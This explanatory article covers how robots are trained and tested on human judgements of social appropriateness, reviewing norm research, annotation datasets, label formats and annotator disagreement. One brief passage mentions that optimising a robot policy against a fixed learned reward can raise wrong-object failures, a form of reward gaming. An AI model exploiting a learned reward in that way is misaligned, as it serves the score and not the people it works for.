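# Training Embodied Agents on Human Judgements of Social Appropriateness

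## What does it mean to train a robot on judgements of appropriateness?

Training a robot on judgements of appropriateness means asking people whether a robot's actions fit a social situation, recording their answers, and using those answers to change how the robot behaves. *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a collection of scenes for testing robots' social judgement, gives a household example of why this training might be useful. Someone asks a robot for a cup of water, and the robot brings it in a glass that belongs to another person. The robot has completed the task, but it has broken an unstated social norm, a shared expectation about how to behave in a given situation. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes a similar case, in which a robot may navigate without a fault and still violate an occupant's privacy by entering a room marked "Do Not Disturb".

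### Agents, policies and rewards

The robot in the kitchen is an embodied agent, meaning a robot or simulated body that perceives a physical scene and acts in it. Its policy is the learned rule it uses to choose its next action from what it perceives. In many current systems, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text, helps choose the actions. Given a view of the kitchen and the request for water, a VLM can serve as a planner, which means it writes out the steps: find a glass, fill it, carry it to the sofa.

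A reward is a number that scores what the agent has done. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its behaviour gets more reward. For a long time, engineers wrote the reward by hand for each task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put a bowl on a plate. The reward combines the distance to the target with a test for success, which checks that the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open. A similar reward for the cup of water would give a full score for the wrong glass, because it does not take ownership into account.

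A reward model replaces the handwritten formula with a model trained or prompted to score behaviour as people would. The survey by Liang and colleagues covers 114 such methods. They score how well a robot does a task, and the survey's own tests use manipulation tasks with no social content, like the one with the bowl and plate. Training on appropriateness uses the same kind of model to score how socially appropriate the robot's behaviour is.

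### Why not write the rules down?

The right action depends on facts outside the request, so adding a rule against using another person's glass would not fix the water robot. Guests drink from their host's glasses all the time, and a host may keep one glass that nobody else touches. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated weeks in several households, describes a resident who is tying their shoes by the door and says that it is raining. If the resident has said on an earlier morning that they cycle to work, the robot should bring a rain jacket instead of the more obvious umbrella. If they drive and need no rain gear, it may have nothing to bring.

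In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) measured how specific norms are to their settings. They showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and asked them to type what one should do there (prescriptions) or what one may not do (prohibitions). The researchers then took the ten most widely shared answers of each kind for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. The scenes included places as different as a cave and a boardroom, so the figures probably understate how many norms would carry over from one kitchen to another. Still, a programmer who wants to list the prescriptions has to start almost from scratch for each new kind of place.

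Norms also conflict. Malle and colleagues note that a nurse's robot should be quiet in a patient's room, yet should answer when the patient asks a question and announce itself when it brings medication. Describing the situation in more detail resolves that conflict, but not one such as lying to save a life, where the robot cannot satisfy both norms and would need to know how strongly people demand each. A norm can also conflict with the robot's own task, as when being polite takes time. Current systems have even more trouble with conflicts between people. All the frontier models that Kim and colleagues tested did worst in the set of episodes built around several residents at once, especially where the residents' requests competed.

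People seldom state the norms they expect others to follow. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that these are informal rules, and that they cover even how close one stands to someone in conversation. Each scenario in *NormAct* (2026), another benchmark for embodied agents, pairs an ordinary stated goal with a norm that the instruction leaves out, such as waiting in a queue or respecting belongings. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) says that norms are hard to encode in an explicit reward function because they are implicit and depend on context. In *Moral Learning*, Nichols (2026) argues that even people must learn many norms, partly because norms differ between cultures.

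### What people do, what they approve of and what they put up with

Whoever trains a robot to follow human norms must decide what it should learn from, and people's behaviour, the obvious source, can mislead. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) introduced the distinction that most later work uses, between descriptive norms, which are what most people do, and injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because they usually agree.

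A study of littering separates what people commonly do from what they approve of. Cialdini and his colleagues observed 139 visitors returning to their cars in a hospital parking garage, where each found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin in sight. Every two hours, the experimenters switched the garage between littered and clean. Overall, 41 per cent of visitors dropped the handbill in the littered garage and 11 per cent in the clean one, although people presumably disapproved of littering equally in both. For some visitors, an accomplice drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of them. Of these visitors, 54 per cent littered in the dirty garage and 6 per cent in the clean one, compared with 32 and 14 per cent when the accomplice merely walked past.

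The fall from 14 to 6 per cent in the clean garage was too small to be statistically significant on its own, and a 2021 replication contradicted that part of the account. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, reports that the state of the surroundings again influenced littering, but that even a single piece of litter could lead people to break the rule. The influence of the surroundings is the main effect and the one that matters for robots, because a robot that copied visitors to the dirty garage would learn to litter. Malle and colleagues point out a second weakness of learning by observation. People rarely break a prohibition they respect, so a watching robot sees few violations to learn from. Asking people for their judgement avoids both problems, because a question such as "is this proper?" is directly about the injunctive norm.

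However, what people say one should do is a poor guide to what they will tolerate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a 1934 report in which the sociologist Richard LaPiere contrasted widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States with the tolerant behaviour he witnessed. Groups also tend to accept more deviance from a norm that is new or seems unimportant. Nichols distinguishes the thought that people shouldn't do something from the thought that I am required to stop them. Someone can have the first without the second. McDonald and Crandall (2015) write that when a group does respond to a breach, its members first talk to the offender, and if that fails and the norm is important, the offender loses status or a place in the group. In a household, people might first tell the robot sharply "not that one", and later stop asking it for water.

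An appropriateness label is an annotator's recorded judgement of an action in a scene. An annotator is a person paid or asked to judge recorded, drawn or described situations for a dataset. Acceptability is how the people affected by the robot's behaviour regard it in the situation itself. The label "improper" on the borrowed glass may be correct as a statement of the norm even if the owner of the glass doesn't mind. Annotators may also approve an action that the person standing in the kitchen finds intolerable.

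Labels also depend on how the question is worded. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four codes, among them a dress code and a policy for school meals, and had people judge 2,000 pictures or short texts under each. One group answered factual questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people in each group judged every item. The factual answers implied more violations than the second group reported, even though the rules depended only on those facts. For the meals, the two groups differed significantly on 37.8 per cent of the items. Models trained on the factual answers then found too many violations. The study involved no robots, but the same applies to labels for a kitchen robot. Asking whether a glass belongs to someone else will not yield the same labels as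 asking whether it was wrong to take it.

### From the scene to the encounter

The procedure begins with a scene, such as an image of an office kitchen with four glasses on the counter, one of them marked with a name. The choice of scenes limits what the robot can learn, and suitable real images are scarce. Fang and colleagues gathered about 44,000 images from the web and kept 223 after filtering. They used image generators to make the other 1,812 scenes in their dataset. Sampling is therefore the first source of error. A glass that has no name on it, but that one colleague has used every day for years, is unlikely to be included because a single picture can't show whose it is.

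Each scene then needs candidate actions, such as taking the nearest glass, taking an unmarked one or asking which one to use. For *RobotEQ*, a language model proposed the actions, and the researchers removed the model's own verdicts before showing the list to annotators, who marked each action as proper, improper or invalid. The labels reflect the judgements of people with a background in AI, who were instructed to take the robot's perspective rather than that of the person whose glass was taken.

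Three annotators judged each action, and the majority judgement became its consensus label, a single label made from several people's judgements. The label doesn't show whether anyone disagreed, because a two-to-one vote and a unanimous vote produce the same label. That disagreement matters in a household, where a robot's conduct is still a problem if one person in three objects to it.

Fang and colleagues use their labels mainly to test models. Turning judgements into behaviour takes two more steps. One trains a reward model to predict the judgements, and the other uses reinforcement learning to change the policy so that it earns a higher predicted reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to combine these steps in Atari games and simulated robot movement, neither of which has social content. People watched pairs of clips,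 each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. The reward model learned from their choices while the policy trained, and people compared new clips as the behaviour changed.

In the kitchen, the learned score has to cover glasses and counters that no annotator saw, and it may generalise badly. If every forbidden glass in the training images had a name on it, the model may have learned to penalise written names and accept any unmarked glass. Such a flaw does limited harm while the score only helps to choose among a few sensible plans. Liang and colleagues observe that choosing requires only that the score rank the candidates correctly, whereas training optimises a policy against the score, so a reward model needs to be more accurate the more strongly it is optimised against. This follows Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target.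 They cite a manipulation experiment, again without social content, in which training against a fixed learned reward could raise both the success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures.

The last stage is deployment, when the robot uses the trained policy around people. The kitchen now has an owner for each glass, its own customs, and someone who may be in a hurry or in a bad mood. No earlier stage has measured acceptability, so if the robot's makers do not measure it during deployment, the labels will be their only evidence of it.

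### The case for and against

Supporters of the method can argue that no list of rules covers every situation, and that people find it easier to judge behaviour than to write rules for it. Christiano and colleagues make the second point using the example of scrambling an egg, a task for which nobody knows how to write a suitable reward. Their contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Work by Malle and colleagues gives some support to the argument as it applies to norms. When people typed norms from memory, agreement fell quickly after the first few. Another 100 people, who only had to press a key for yes or no, almost unanimously recognised the prescriptions that belonged to a scene. But they also accepted about half of those borrowed from other scenes, so part of that agreement may be a readiness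 to say yes.

The objection is that a label records an opinion about a picture, given by an annotator whom the action doesn't affect. A still image also leaves out much of what determines how people react to an action, such as how fast the robot approached or what it said as it reached across the counter. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their data lack video and sound, and that their results may reflect their own annotators' threshold for what is appropriate, since the group lacked cultural diversity.

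## How are judgements of robot behaviour collected?

The practice of asking large numbers of people to write down and grade everyday norms comes from research on language models. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Forbes, Hwang and colleagues took 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short stories, and asked crowd workers to write one to five "rules of thumb" for each. One situation is punching a friend who stole from the narrator, and its rules include that injuring a person is unacceptable, that people should not steal, and that it is OK to want revenge. Workers then labelled each rule with 12 attributes, including how good or bad the action is, how many people would probably agree, how much cultural pressure people feel about it, and whether it is legal. The collection holds 292,000 rules and covers the English-speaking cultures of North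 America.

Most of the rules have only one set of grades, but 400 have grades from 50 people each. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) is a follow-up study of those 400. The researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the annotators' gender, age and income because the public release omits them.

Later projects built on this material. *Moral Stories* (2021) put norms from *Social Chemistry 101* into short narratives, each with one action that follows the norm and one that breaks it. Delphi (2021), a language model trained on a large pool of such judgements, returned a short verdict on any action a user typed in. *NormBank* (2023) is closer to what a robot needs because it ties norms to places. It covers 129 settings, such as a bus or an elevator, along with the roles people play there and 404 features of the environment.

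Text still leaves out a good deal. One rule in the collection by Forbes and colleagues is that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. Whoever wrote the rule had already picked out the two facts that matter, the noise and the hour, but a robot in a kitchen has to pick them out from everything else it can see and hear. Forbes and colleagues also asked workers to avoid rules that were too specific, so the rules seldom mention how far away someone is or which way they are facing. The texts also describe the behaviour of humans rather than robots. In *SocNav1* (2019), a dataset of navigation scenes, Manso, Núñez and colleagues point out that people generally expect a robot to keep further away than another person would, perhaps because robots are noisy and seem unpredictable.

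### Navigation scenes

A *SocNav1* scene is a diagram of an area eight metres square, seen from above. The robot is a red symbol in the centre, people are blue, objects are green, and parallel lines join people to the people or objects they are interacting with. A program placed everything at random. Annotators judged only the robot's position. They moved a slider from 0 ("unacceptable") to 100 ("perfect") to show how much the robot disturbed the people in the room as a whole, and could skip a scene if unsure.

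Written guidelines partly determined the scores. A collision with a person had to score 0, and a robot that intruded on the space between two people in conversation could score at most 20. Scores had to be lower when the robot came closer or interrupted more people, and higher in crowded rooms, where people accept less distance.

Twelve people produced the 9,280 labels in two weeks. All were middle-class residents of Spain aged 22 to 45. Three were researchers on the project and the others were computer science students. Of the 5,735 scenes they labelled, 2,761 were each labelled by only one person. Manso and colleagues used weighted kappa to check agreement on 522 scenes that the same three people had labelled. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it gives partial credit when labels are close. Pairs of annotators scored between 0.61 and 0.71. When annotators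 labelled a scene twice, agreement with their own earlier labels was between 0.76 and 0.84. The shared guidelines probably account for some of the agreement, since two people who apply the same rule will agree even if their own judgements would have differed.

The researchers acknowledge that the labels record people's predictions of how they would feel rather than their reactions in the actual situation. They chose drawings partly because drawings can show situations that would be unsafe to stage, such as collisions.

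A still diagram can't show a robot heading towards someone at speed. *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021) introduced a successor, SocNav2, in which the robot and the people move. Six annotators scored 13,406 samples on two statements. The first is that the robot disturbs nobody, and the second adds that it is moving efficiently towards its goal. With both scores, a model can learn to tell whether a robot that disturbs nobody is also making efficient progress.

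### Household actions

A domestic robot also has to decide when to mop the floor. *Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2022) presented MANNERS-DB, a dataset of pictures of a simulated living room. A program varied the scenes, which could include up to nine people, up to two children, an animal, a group standing together, people on the sofa, and music playing. In each picture, either a circle marks the area where the robot would work or an arrow marks the direction it would move.

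Annotators rated eight actions per picture, from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate"). Seven were the same for circles and arrows: vacuuming, mopping, and carrying warm food, cold food, drinks, small objects or large objects. The eighth was picking things up in the circle pictures and starting a conversation in the arrow pictures. About 15 English-speaking crowd workers rated each scene. They had to say whether it contained a child or an animal, to show that they had looked at it, and they also explained their ratings in writing.

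An extension, MannersDB+, shows each of three robots (Pepper, Nao and PR2) in 1,000 scenes and collects ratings of nine actions. Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024), whose system *GRACE* predicts such ratings, report that MannersDB+ had 9,238 annotators. But Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), who had to know which person gave each rating for their work on *StARS*, count 444 annotators and 9,238 annotations, where an annotation is one person's full set of ratings for one scene. MannersDB+ therefore has almost exactly as many annotations as *SocNav1* has labels, but its annotators judged about 21 scenes each, while the dozen annotators of *SocNav1* supplied an average of 773 labels each.

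In *Mind the Context*, Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026) added OfficeDB, which has 3,000 scenes in offices, a hallway and a meeting room. They added it because appropriate behaviour can depend on the place, even when people are arranged in the same way. For example, cleaning may be fine in an occupied living room but disruptive in a meeting.

MannersDB+ has more scenes than MANNERS-DB but only about three opinions on each, which makes its averages less reliable. Tjomsland and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between scenes rather than between raters. For a single rater judging vacuuming inside the circle it was 0.317, and for carrying cold food it was 0.043. For the average of all the raters, the figures rose to 0.848 and 0.355. The standard formula for the reliability of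 an average of $k$ ratings, where $r$ is the single-rater value, is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With three raters, it gives about 0.58 for vacuuming and 0.12 for carrying cold food. These figures are only estimates for MannersDB+, which has different scenes and raters. But if its raters agree no better, its consensus labels for carrying food are mostly noise.

### What predicts the ratings

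Distance had the clearest effect on ratings in MANNERS-DB. Ratings rose with the robot's distance from a group for every action except starting a conversation, which people preferred close up. The effect was strongest for vacuuming, mopping and carrying large objects, which Tjomsland and colleagues call intrusive. A robot standing inside a group got lower ratings for everything but conversation. The number of people in the room made little difference, except for vacuuming and mopping. Annotators rated conversation highest when the robot and the nearest person faced each other, and the other actions highest when neither faced the other.

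Ratings for starting a conversation were highest in what the anthropologist Edward Hall called the intimate zone, the space people reserve for those they embrace, and fell steadily with distance. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a peak further out because earlier studies found that people meeting a robot for the first time prefer to keep it at a social distance. Perhaps people more readily approve of a robot at very close range when it is standing next to a figure in a picture than next to them.

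The written reasons show that a low rating does not always mean that the robot would be rude. In an empty living room, annotators rated serving food slightly below cleaning, and one explained that the robot could do jobs there "but not provide services to others". Serving food in an empty room is pointless rather than rude, but the five-point scale does not distinguish between the two. Annotators also assumed context that the picture did not show. When a robot was moving away from a group, some approved of its carrying food because it could be clearing away what the group had left.

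Tjomsland and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the ratings from 29 numbers that describe each scene, such as the distance to the nearest child. The networks did not receive the pictures, so the task did not test perception. The plain network's root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones, was 0.46 of a point on the five-point scale, averaged over all 16 combinations of action and marking. A Bayesian network, which also estimates its own uncertainty, had an error of 0.48. When the networks had to learn the actions one after another, the error rose to 0.97 for the plain network and to 0.63 for a Bayesian version designed to preserve what it had already learned. Part of the increase comes from having far fewer examples per action.

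An error of half a point does not by itself show that a model has learned how ratings depend on the scene. The plain network's errors ranged from 0.38 to 0.47 for carrying food, drinks and small objects, the tasks whose ratings depended least on the scene, and from 0.49 to 0.55 for vacuuming, mopping and carrying large objects. If carrying drinks is rated 4 in nearly every scene, a model that always predicts 4 will seldom be far wrong, but it will have learned nothing about when to carry drinks.

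Karpinski and colleagues' results show the same problem. They gave home and office scenes to three small VLMs that had not been trained on the ratings. The VLMs missed the average human rating by 0.84 to 0.86 of a point, not much worse than the 0.78 for the researchers' own trained model. But the correlation between the VLMs' scores and the human ones was 0.22 at best and negative for one of them, compared with 0.55 for the trained model. A model can therefore have a low error and still fail almost completely to tell good moments from bad. The VLMs had at most three billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger ones.

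The choice of target matters as much as the measure. When Doğan and colleagues trained the plain network from MANNERS-DB on MannersDB+, its error was 1.21. Much of the gap probably arises because they kept several people's ratings of the same picture as separate samples, and a model given only the scene must make the same prediction for people who disagree. When they gave their own model each annotator's written reason, sorted into categories such as safety, crowding and closeness, the error fell to about 1.1. A robot in someone's home would have to ask people for such reasons.

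### RobotEQ and its robot-view images

The datasets described so far use a fixed list of actions in a few kinds of room. *RobotEQ*, the benchmark by Fang and colleagues and the source of the borrowed-glass example, varies both the places and the actions. Its scenes fall into ten categories and 56 subcategories, including hospitals, fish farms, mosques and private homes.

For each subcategory, a language model wrote about a hundred candidate scenarios, each required to contain a socially meaningful decision. A model from another company removed near-duplicates. Other models turned the remaining scenarios into pictures from the robot's point of view and checked the pictures against seven criteria, such as plausible human bodies and visible social cues like gaze or posture. People then compared the original and edited versions, asked for further changes, and threw out pictures that still looked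 artificial. The real photographs came from 1,344 web searches.

For each request, the language model had to propose five actions that it classed as proper and five that it classed as improper, all physically possible for a robot. The researchers removed actions that people could judge without the picture, such as those that would be wrong anywhere.

Fang and colleagues recruited more than ten undergraduate and master's students as candidate annotators, trained them on the three labels (proper, improper and invalid), and tested them on 20 items. An expert reviewed and corrected the majority answers, and the seven students whose answers came closest to the corrected ones became the annotators. Three annotators labelled each action. If they chose three different labels, more people judged the action until one label had a majority. Experts reviewed actions with low agreement and decided whether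 to discard them. In a final review, experts checked the labels for consistency across scenes.

This procedure gives clean labels, but it also raises the measured agreement because it removes people whose answers differ from the majority's, and then some of the actions on which the remaining people differ. Fang and colleagues take the high agreement among their annotators as a sign that the labels reflect a social consensus, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they had selected for it.

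The finished dataset has 2,035 scenes and 3,171 judged actions, of which 63.2 per cent are proper and the rest improper. Another 3,300 questions are about which of four regions or routes marked in a picture are suitable, for example for a robot that has to cross a room without walking into a photographer's shot. A question can have several right answers.

Two of the benchmark's scores take account of individual annotators. The probability of agreement (PA) is the chance that the model gives the same answer as an annotator picked at random:

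$$\mathrm{PA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} m_u$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, and $m_u$ is the share of the annotators of question $u$ who gave the same answer as the model. The consensus-weighted version (CWPA) divides each question's result by $h_u$, the share of annotators who gave the most common answer:

$$\mathrm{CWPA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} \frac{m_u}{h_u}$$

Suppose two annotators call taking the nearest glass improper and one calls it proper. Under PA, a model that answers "improper" scores 2/3 and one that answers "proper" scores 1/3. CWPA divides these scores by 2/3, giving 1 and 1/2. If all three annotators had said "improper", the answer "proper" would have scored 0 under both measures. A model therefore loses less under CWPA for siding with a minority than for contradicting every annotator. On questions that split two to one, a model that picked either answer with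 equal probability would average 0.75, so a CWPA score should not be read as a percentage of correct answers.

Fang and colleagues use a third score, Macro-F1, as their main measure. It scores a model separately on identifying proper and improper actions, then averages the two results, so both labels count equally even though proper actions are more common. A model that called every action proper would be right 63.2 per cent of the time, but its Macro-F1 would be only about 39.

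| | Macro-F1, generated images | Macro-F1, real images | CWPA, average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.4 | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 75.4 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) | 71.2 | 69.6 | 67.2 |
| UGround-V1 (7 billion parameters) | 61.4 | 76.5 | 61.9 |

The newest models in this comparison date from April 2026. GPT-5.5 had the best average, about 16 Macro-F1 points below humans. General ability explains only part of the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than its predecessor, and a small open model came close to the leaders on the generated images. UGround, a model built to locate buttons on computer screens, scored best on the real photographs but poorly on the generated images. There were only 223 photographs, so small differences on that part of the test are weak evidence. On the questions about regions and routes,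 humans scored 84.4 and the best model scored 60.5.

Written norms helped the weaker models most. Fang and colleagues gave several models social guidelines for the robot's role, on matters such as distance, touch and privacy. Macro-F1 on the generated images rose from 60.3 to 69.2 for Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash, a fast commercial model, but did not improve for GPT-5.5. The stronger model may already have learned such rules from text. If so, its remaining errors come from applying them to a particular scene.

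Some of those errors are debatable. In one scene, children reach for dangerous drugs in a pharmacy, and a robot moves between them and the shelf and blocks their hands with its body. GPT-5.5 judged this acceptable, as many parents would, but the consensus label is "improper", and Fang and colleagues describe the model as too aggressive because a milder warning was possible.

### Four ways to label one scene

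An annotator can rate an action, accept or reject it, pick the best of several, or compare two. The table compares these formats for a scene from MannersDB+ in which a robot stands close to people in a crowded living room. It gives four of the nine ratings that Doğan and colleagues print for the scene, followed by the answers the same person would have given in the other formats if they were consistent and counted a 4 or 5 as acceptable.

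| Format | Question | Labels for the crowded room |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How appropriate is each action, from 1 to 5? | Vacuuming 1, carrying large objects 2, carrying drinks 4, starting a conversation 5 |
| Yes or no | Is each action appropriate? | Vacuuming no, large objects no, drinks yes, conversation yes |
| Best of several | Which action is most appropriate? | Starting a conversation |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two is more appropriate? | Conversation over drinks, drinks over large objects, large objects over vacuuming |

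The rating holds the most information, and the other three rows can be derived from it. But people use scales differently. Among three *SocNav1* annotators who labelled the same 500 scenes, two favoured extreme scores and one kept more to the middle. One person's 4 may mean the same as another's 5, and an average of 3 may mean that most raters were indifferent or that they were split between 1 and 5.

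With a yes-or-no question, annotators don't have to judge how appropriate an action is. The three *SocNav1* annotators each put about 320 of the 500 scenes in the upper half of the scale, so they drew the line in a similar place even though they used the rest of the scale differently. But a robot trained only on yes-or-no answers can't learn to prefer talking to the guests over bringing them drinks when both are acceptable. It also can't learn that moving a chair would annoy people less than vacuuming, which matters if it must choose between two rejected actions.

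Asking annotators to pick the best action from a list comes closest to what a planner has to do, and EgoNormia, a benchmark built on first-person video, uses this format. The label depends heavily on which actions are listed. If the options in the crowded room were vacuuming, mopping (also rated 1) and carrying large objects, the annotator would have to pick carrying large objects despite considering it inappropriate. Unless the list includes doing nothing or "none of these", the least bad action becomes the recommended one. The region and route questions in *RobotEQ* partly avoid this problem by letting annotators select every acceptable option.

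Pairwise comparison, the method Christiano and colleagues used for their video clips, needs no rating scale, so it avoids differences in how people use one. But it requires many questions, since nine actions make 36 pairs. Comparisons also yield only an order. The line between the actions the annotator rejects and those they accept falls between large objects and drinks, but the data would look the same if it fell between drinks and conversation. One additional yes-or-no question about an action near the middle of the order would show roughly where the line falls.

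## What should be learned when annotators disagree?

Suppose a household robot could either vacuum the living room or carry a chair through it. Half the annotators rate vacuuming 5 and the other half rate it 1, while all of them rate carrying the chair 3. Both actions average 3, so a model trained on averages learns the same score for both, even though half the annotators reject vacuuming and none reject carrying the chair. A majority vote hides such splits too.

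Keeping the individual ratings does not solve the problem if the model sees only the scene. Training usually penalises the squared error, and for a single prediction $c$ the expected squared error over ratings $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-c)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(y) + \left(\mathbb{E}[y]-c\right)^2$$

The model can reduce only the second term, and it does so by predicting the mean. It therefore still learns to answer 3 for vacuuming, two points away from every annotator's answer.

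A model can also learn how much ratings vary. The networks that Tjomsland and colleagues trained on MANNERS-DB output a variance along with each predicted rating, which would separate vacuuming (variance 4) from carrying the chair (variance 0). But different distributions of ratings can have the same mean and variance. If ratings fall evenly on all five points of the scale, the mean is 3 and the variance is 2. The same is true if a quarter of people answer 1, half answer 3 and a quarter answer 5. Yet 40 per cent of people rate the action below 3 in the first case, and only 25 per cent do in the second. The robot also cannot work out from a variance which of the people in the room object.

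### Preferred, acceptable and rejected

*InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recorded preference and rejection separately. A program turned structured descriptions into 210 short text scenarios about a companion robot at home. The robot's options came from a list of 18 behaviours, such as comforting the user, keeping quiet company, retreating or going to its charging dock. One hundred people each answered 40 scenarios in Chinese. For each scenario, they marked which of about ten available behaviours were appropriate and which were inappropriate, and picked their first choice. The authors all work for Xdream Robotics and acknowledge that the scenarios and options reflect their own design assumptions.

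On average, the most popular behaviour in a scenario received 51.5 per cent of first choices. When Xu and colleagues grouped the 18 behaviours into seven categories, the figure rose only to 63.9 per cent, so most of the disagreement was about what kind of action the robot should take. The true level of agreement is probably a little lower, because with about 18 first choices per scenario, some behaviour will lead partly by luck.

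It is unclear how much of this disagreement reflects settled preferences. Each form repeated one scenario, and only 43 respondents made the same first choice both times, while 56 made a different one. The published figures imply that two different respondents would agree between a fifth and a half of the time, so these data don't show that people agree with themselves more than with one another. One repeated item per person is weak evidence, and Xu and colleagues say that it can't distinguish inattention from real changes in preference. In *SocNav1*, by contrast, annotators agreed with their own earlier labels more than with each other's.

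One scenario shows why the separate marks are useful. The robot's battery is low, and it has to move around for a task in about 25 minutes. Of 17 respondents, 14 marked docking as appropriate and two marked it as inappropriate. Of the 16 who gave a valid first choice, 11 chose docking. Twelve respondents marked quiet companionship as appropriate, but only one preferred it. A dataset with one label per scenario would record "dock" and count quiet companionship as an error, even though most respondents accepted it. It would also omit the two judgements that docking was inappropriate.

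The same marks can be used to score a model on whether its action was a respondent's first choice and whether the respondent considered it appropriate. Xu and colleagues asked seven language models to answer every scenario under 16 personality descriptions, and counted each model's answers as votes. The winning action from GPT-5.6-sol matched a respondent's first choice in 41.0 per cent of cases. Always picking the most popular human choice would have matched only 49.1 per cent, because one answer per scenario can't match everyone when respondents disagree. Respondents had marked the model's action as appropriate in 81.5 per cent of cases, including many where it wasn't their first choice.

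In 11.7 per cent of cases, however, the winning action was one that the respondent had explicitly marked as inappropriate. People disagree about what is unacceptable as well as about what is best, so an answer that suits most of them will still offend some, as docking did. Xu and colleagues don't give the lowest rejection rate that a single answer could achieve, so it isn't clear how much of the 11.7 per cent a better model could avoid. A method that ignored the scenario and picked whichever available behaviour people had most often preferred elsewhere did worse than random choice, selecting a rejected action 44.7 per cent of the time compared with 37.3 per cent.

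The language models' answers also varied much less than people's. After adjusting for the number of answers, people gave an average of 4.68 different first choices per scenario, while each model gave between 2.06 and 3.46 across its 16 personalities. A developer who replaced annotators with language models playing different characters would therefore understate how much people disagree. Some of the human variation may come from individuals answering inconsistently, given the result on the repeated item, so the gap in stable preferences could be smaller.

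### Predicting each person's judgement

If people differ in consistent ways, a model can learn who tends to say what. *StARS*, the system by Ozbey and colleagues, borrows a method from the recommender systems that suggest films. Annotators take the place of viewers and scenes take the place of films. The system fills in the ratings that an annotator never gave by using that person's other ratings and other people's ratings of the same scene. In its basic form, the predicted rating by annotator $u$ of action $a$ in scene $i$ is

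$$\hat{y}_{u,i,a} = (p_u \odot q_i)^{\top} r_a + b_u + b_i + b$$

Here $p_u$, $q_i$ and $r_a$ are equal-length lists of numbers that the system learns for the annotator, the scene and the action. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists position by position. The system then multiplies the result by $r_a$ in the same way and adds up the products. The three $b$ terms are offsets for how generous the annotator is, how highly people rate the scene, and the overall average.

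Two numbers per list are enough to reproduce the split over vacuuming. If the offsets add up to 3, the scene is $(-1, 1)$ and vacuuming is $(1, 1)$, then an annotator with the list $(2, 0)$ gets $3 - 2 = 1$, and one with $(0, 2)$ gets $3 + 2 = 5$. The numbers have no preassigned meaning, though the first position might end up representing something like sensitivity to noise.

The full version adds a list $h_i$, which a neural network computes from a description of the scene:

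$$\hat{y}_{u,i,a} = \left(p_u \odot (q_i + h_i) + h_i\right)^{\top} r_a + b_u + b_i + b$$

The second $h_i$ is the same for every annotator. It works as a default when the system knows little about the person.

Ozbey and colleagues compared this method with models that see only the scene. On MannersDB+, the method reduced the error of their best scene-only model from 1.26 to 1.09 points on the five-point scale and raised its correlation with people's ratings from 0.31 to 0.57. The other four models improved by similar amounts. On SocNav1, the correlation rose only from 0.92 to 0.94. This is unsurprising because its twelve annotators followed shared guidelines that left less room for personal standards.

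Part of the gain may come from $b_u$, the generosity offset. If a person rates everything high, accounting for this makes their ratings easier to predict, but the offset raises the predicted ratings of all nine actions together and does little to change which one the robot should choose. The comparison is between the scene-only model and the complete system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from differences in taste.

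Ozbey and colleagues also trained the system on smaller fractions of the data. Accuracy improved fastest when ratings were scarce and levelled off as the researchers approached the full dataset. But even a few scenes yield many scores. Each MannersDB+ annotator judged only about 21 scenes, which comes to nearly 190 scores at nine actions per scene. The researchers also split the data by individual rating forms rather than by annotator, so the people in the test set had usually appeared in training too. The results therefore support using the system to predict more ratings from people already in its training data, but they are weaker evidence that it can predict the ratings of a new guest.

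Doğan and colleagues used people's reasons for their judgements. *GRACE* first predicts whether people will agree about a scene. It uses a language model's ratings directly when it predicts agreement, and corrects them using the annotator's written explanation when it predicts disagreement. With GPT-4o as the language model, *GRACE* reached a correlation of 0.57 with people's ratings, compared with 0.47 for a correction network without explanations. *StARS* achieved about the same correlation as *GRACE* on the same dataset by using the annotator's identity, although the two studies tested on different splits of the data.

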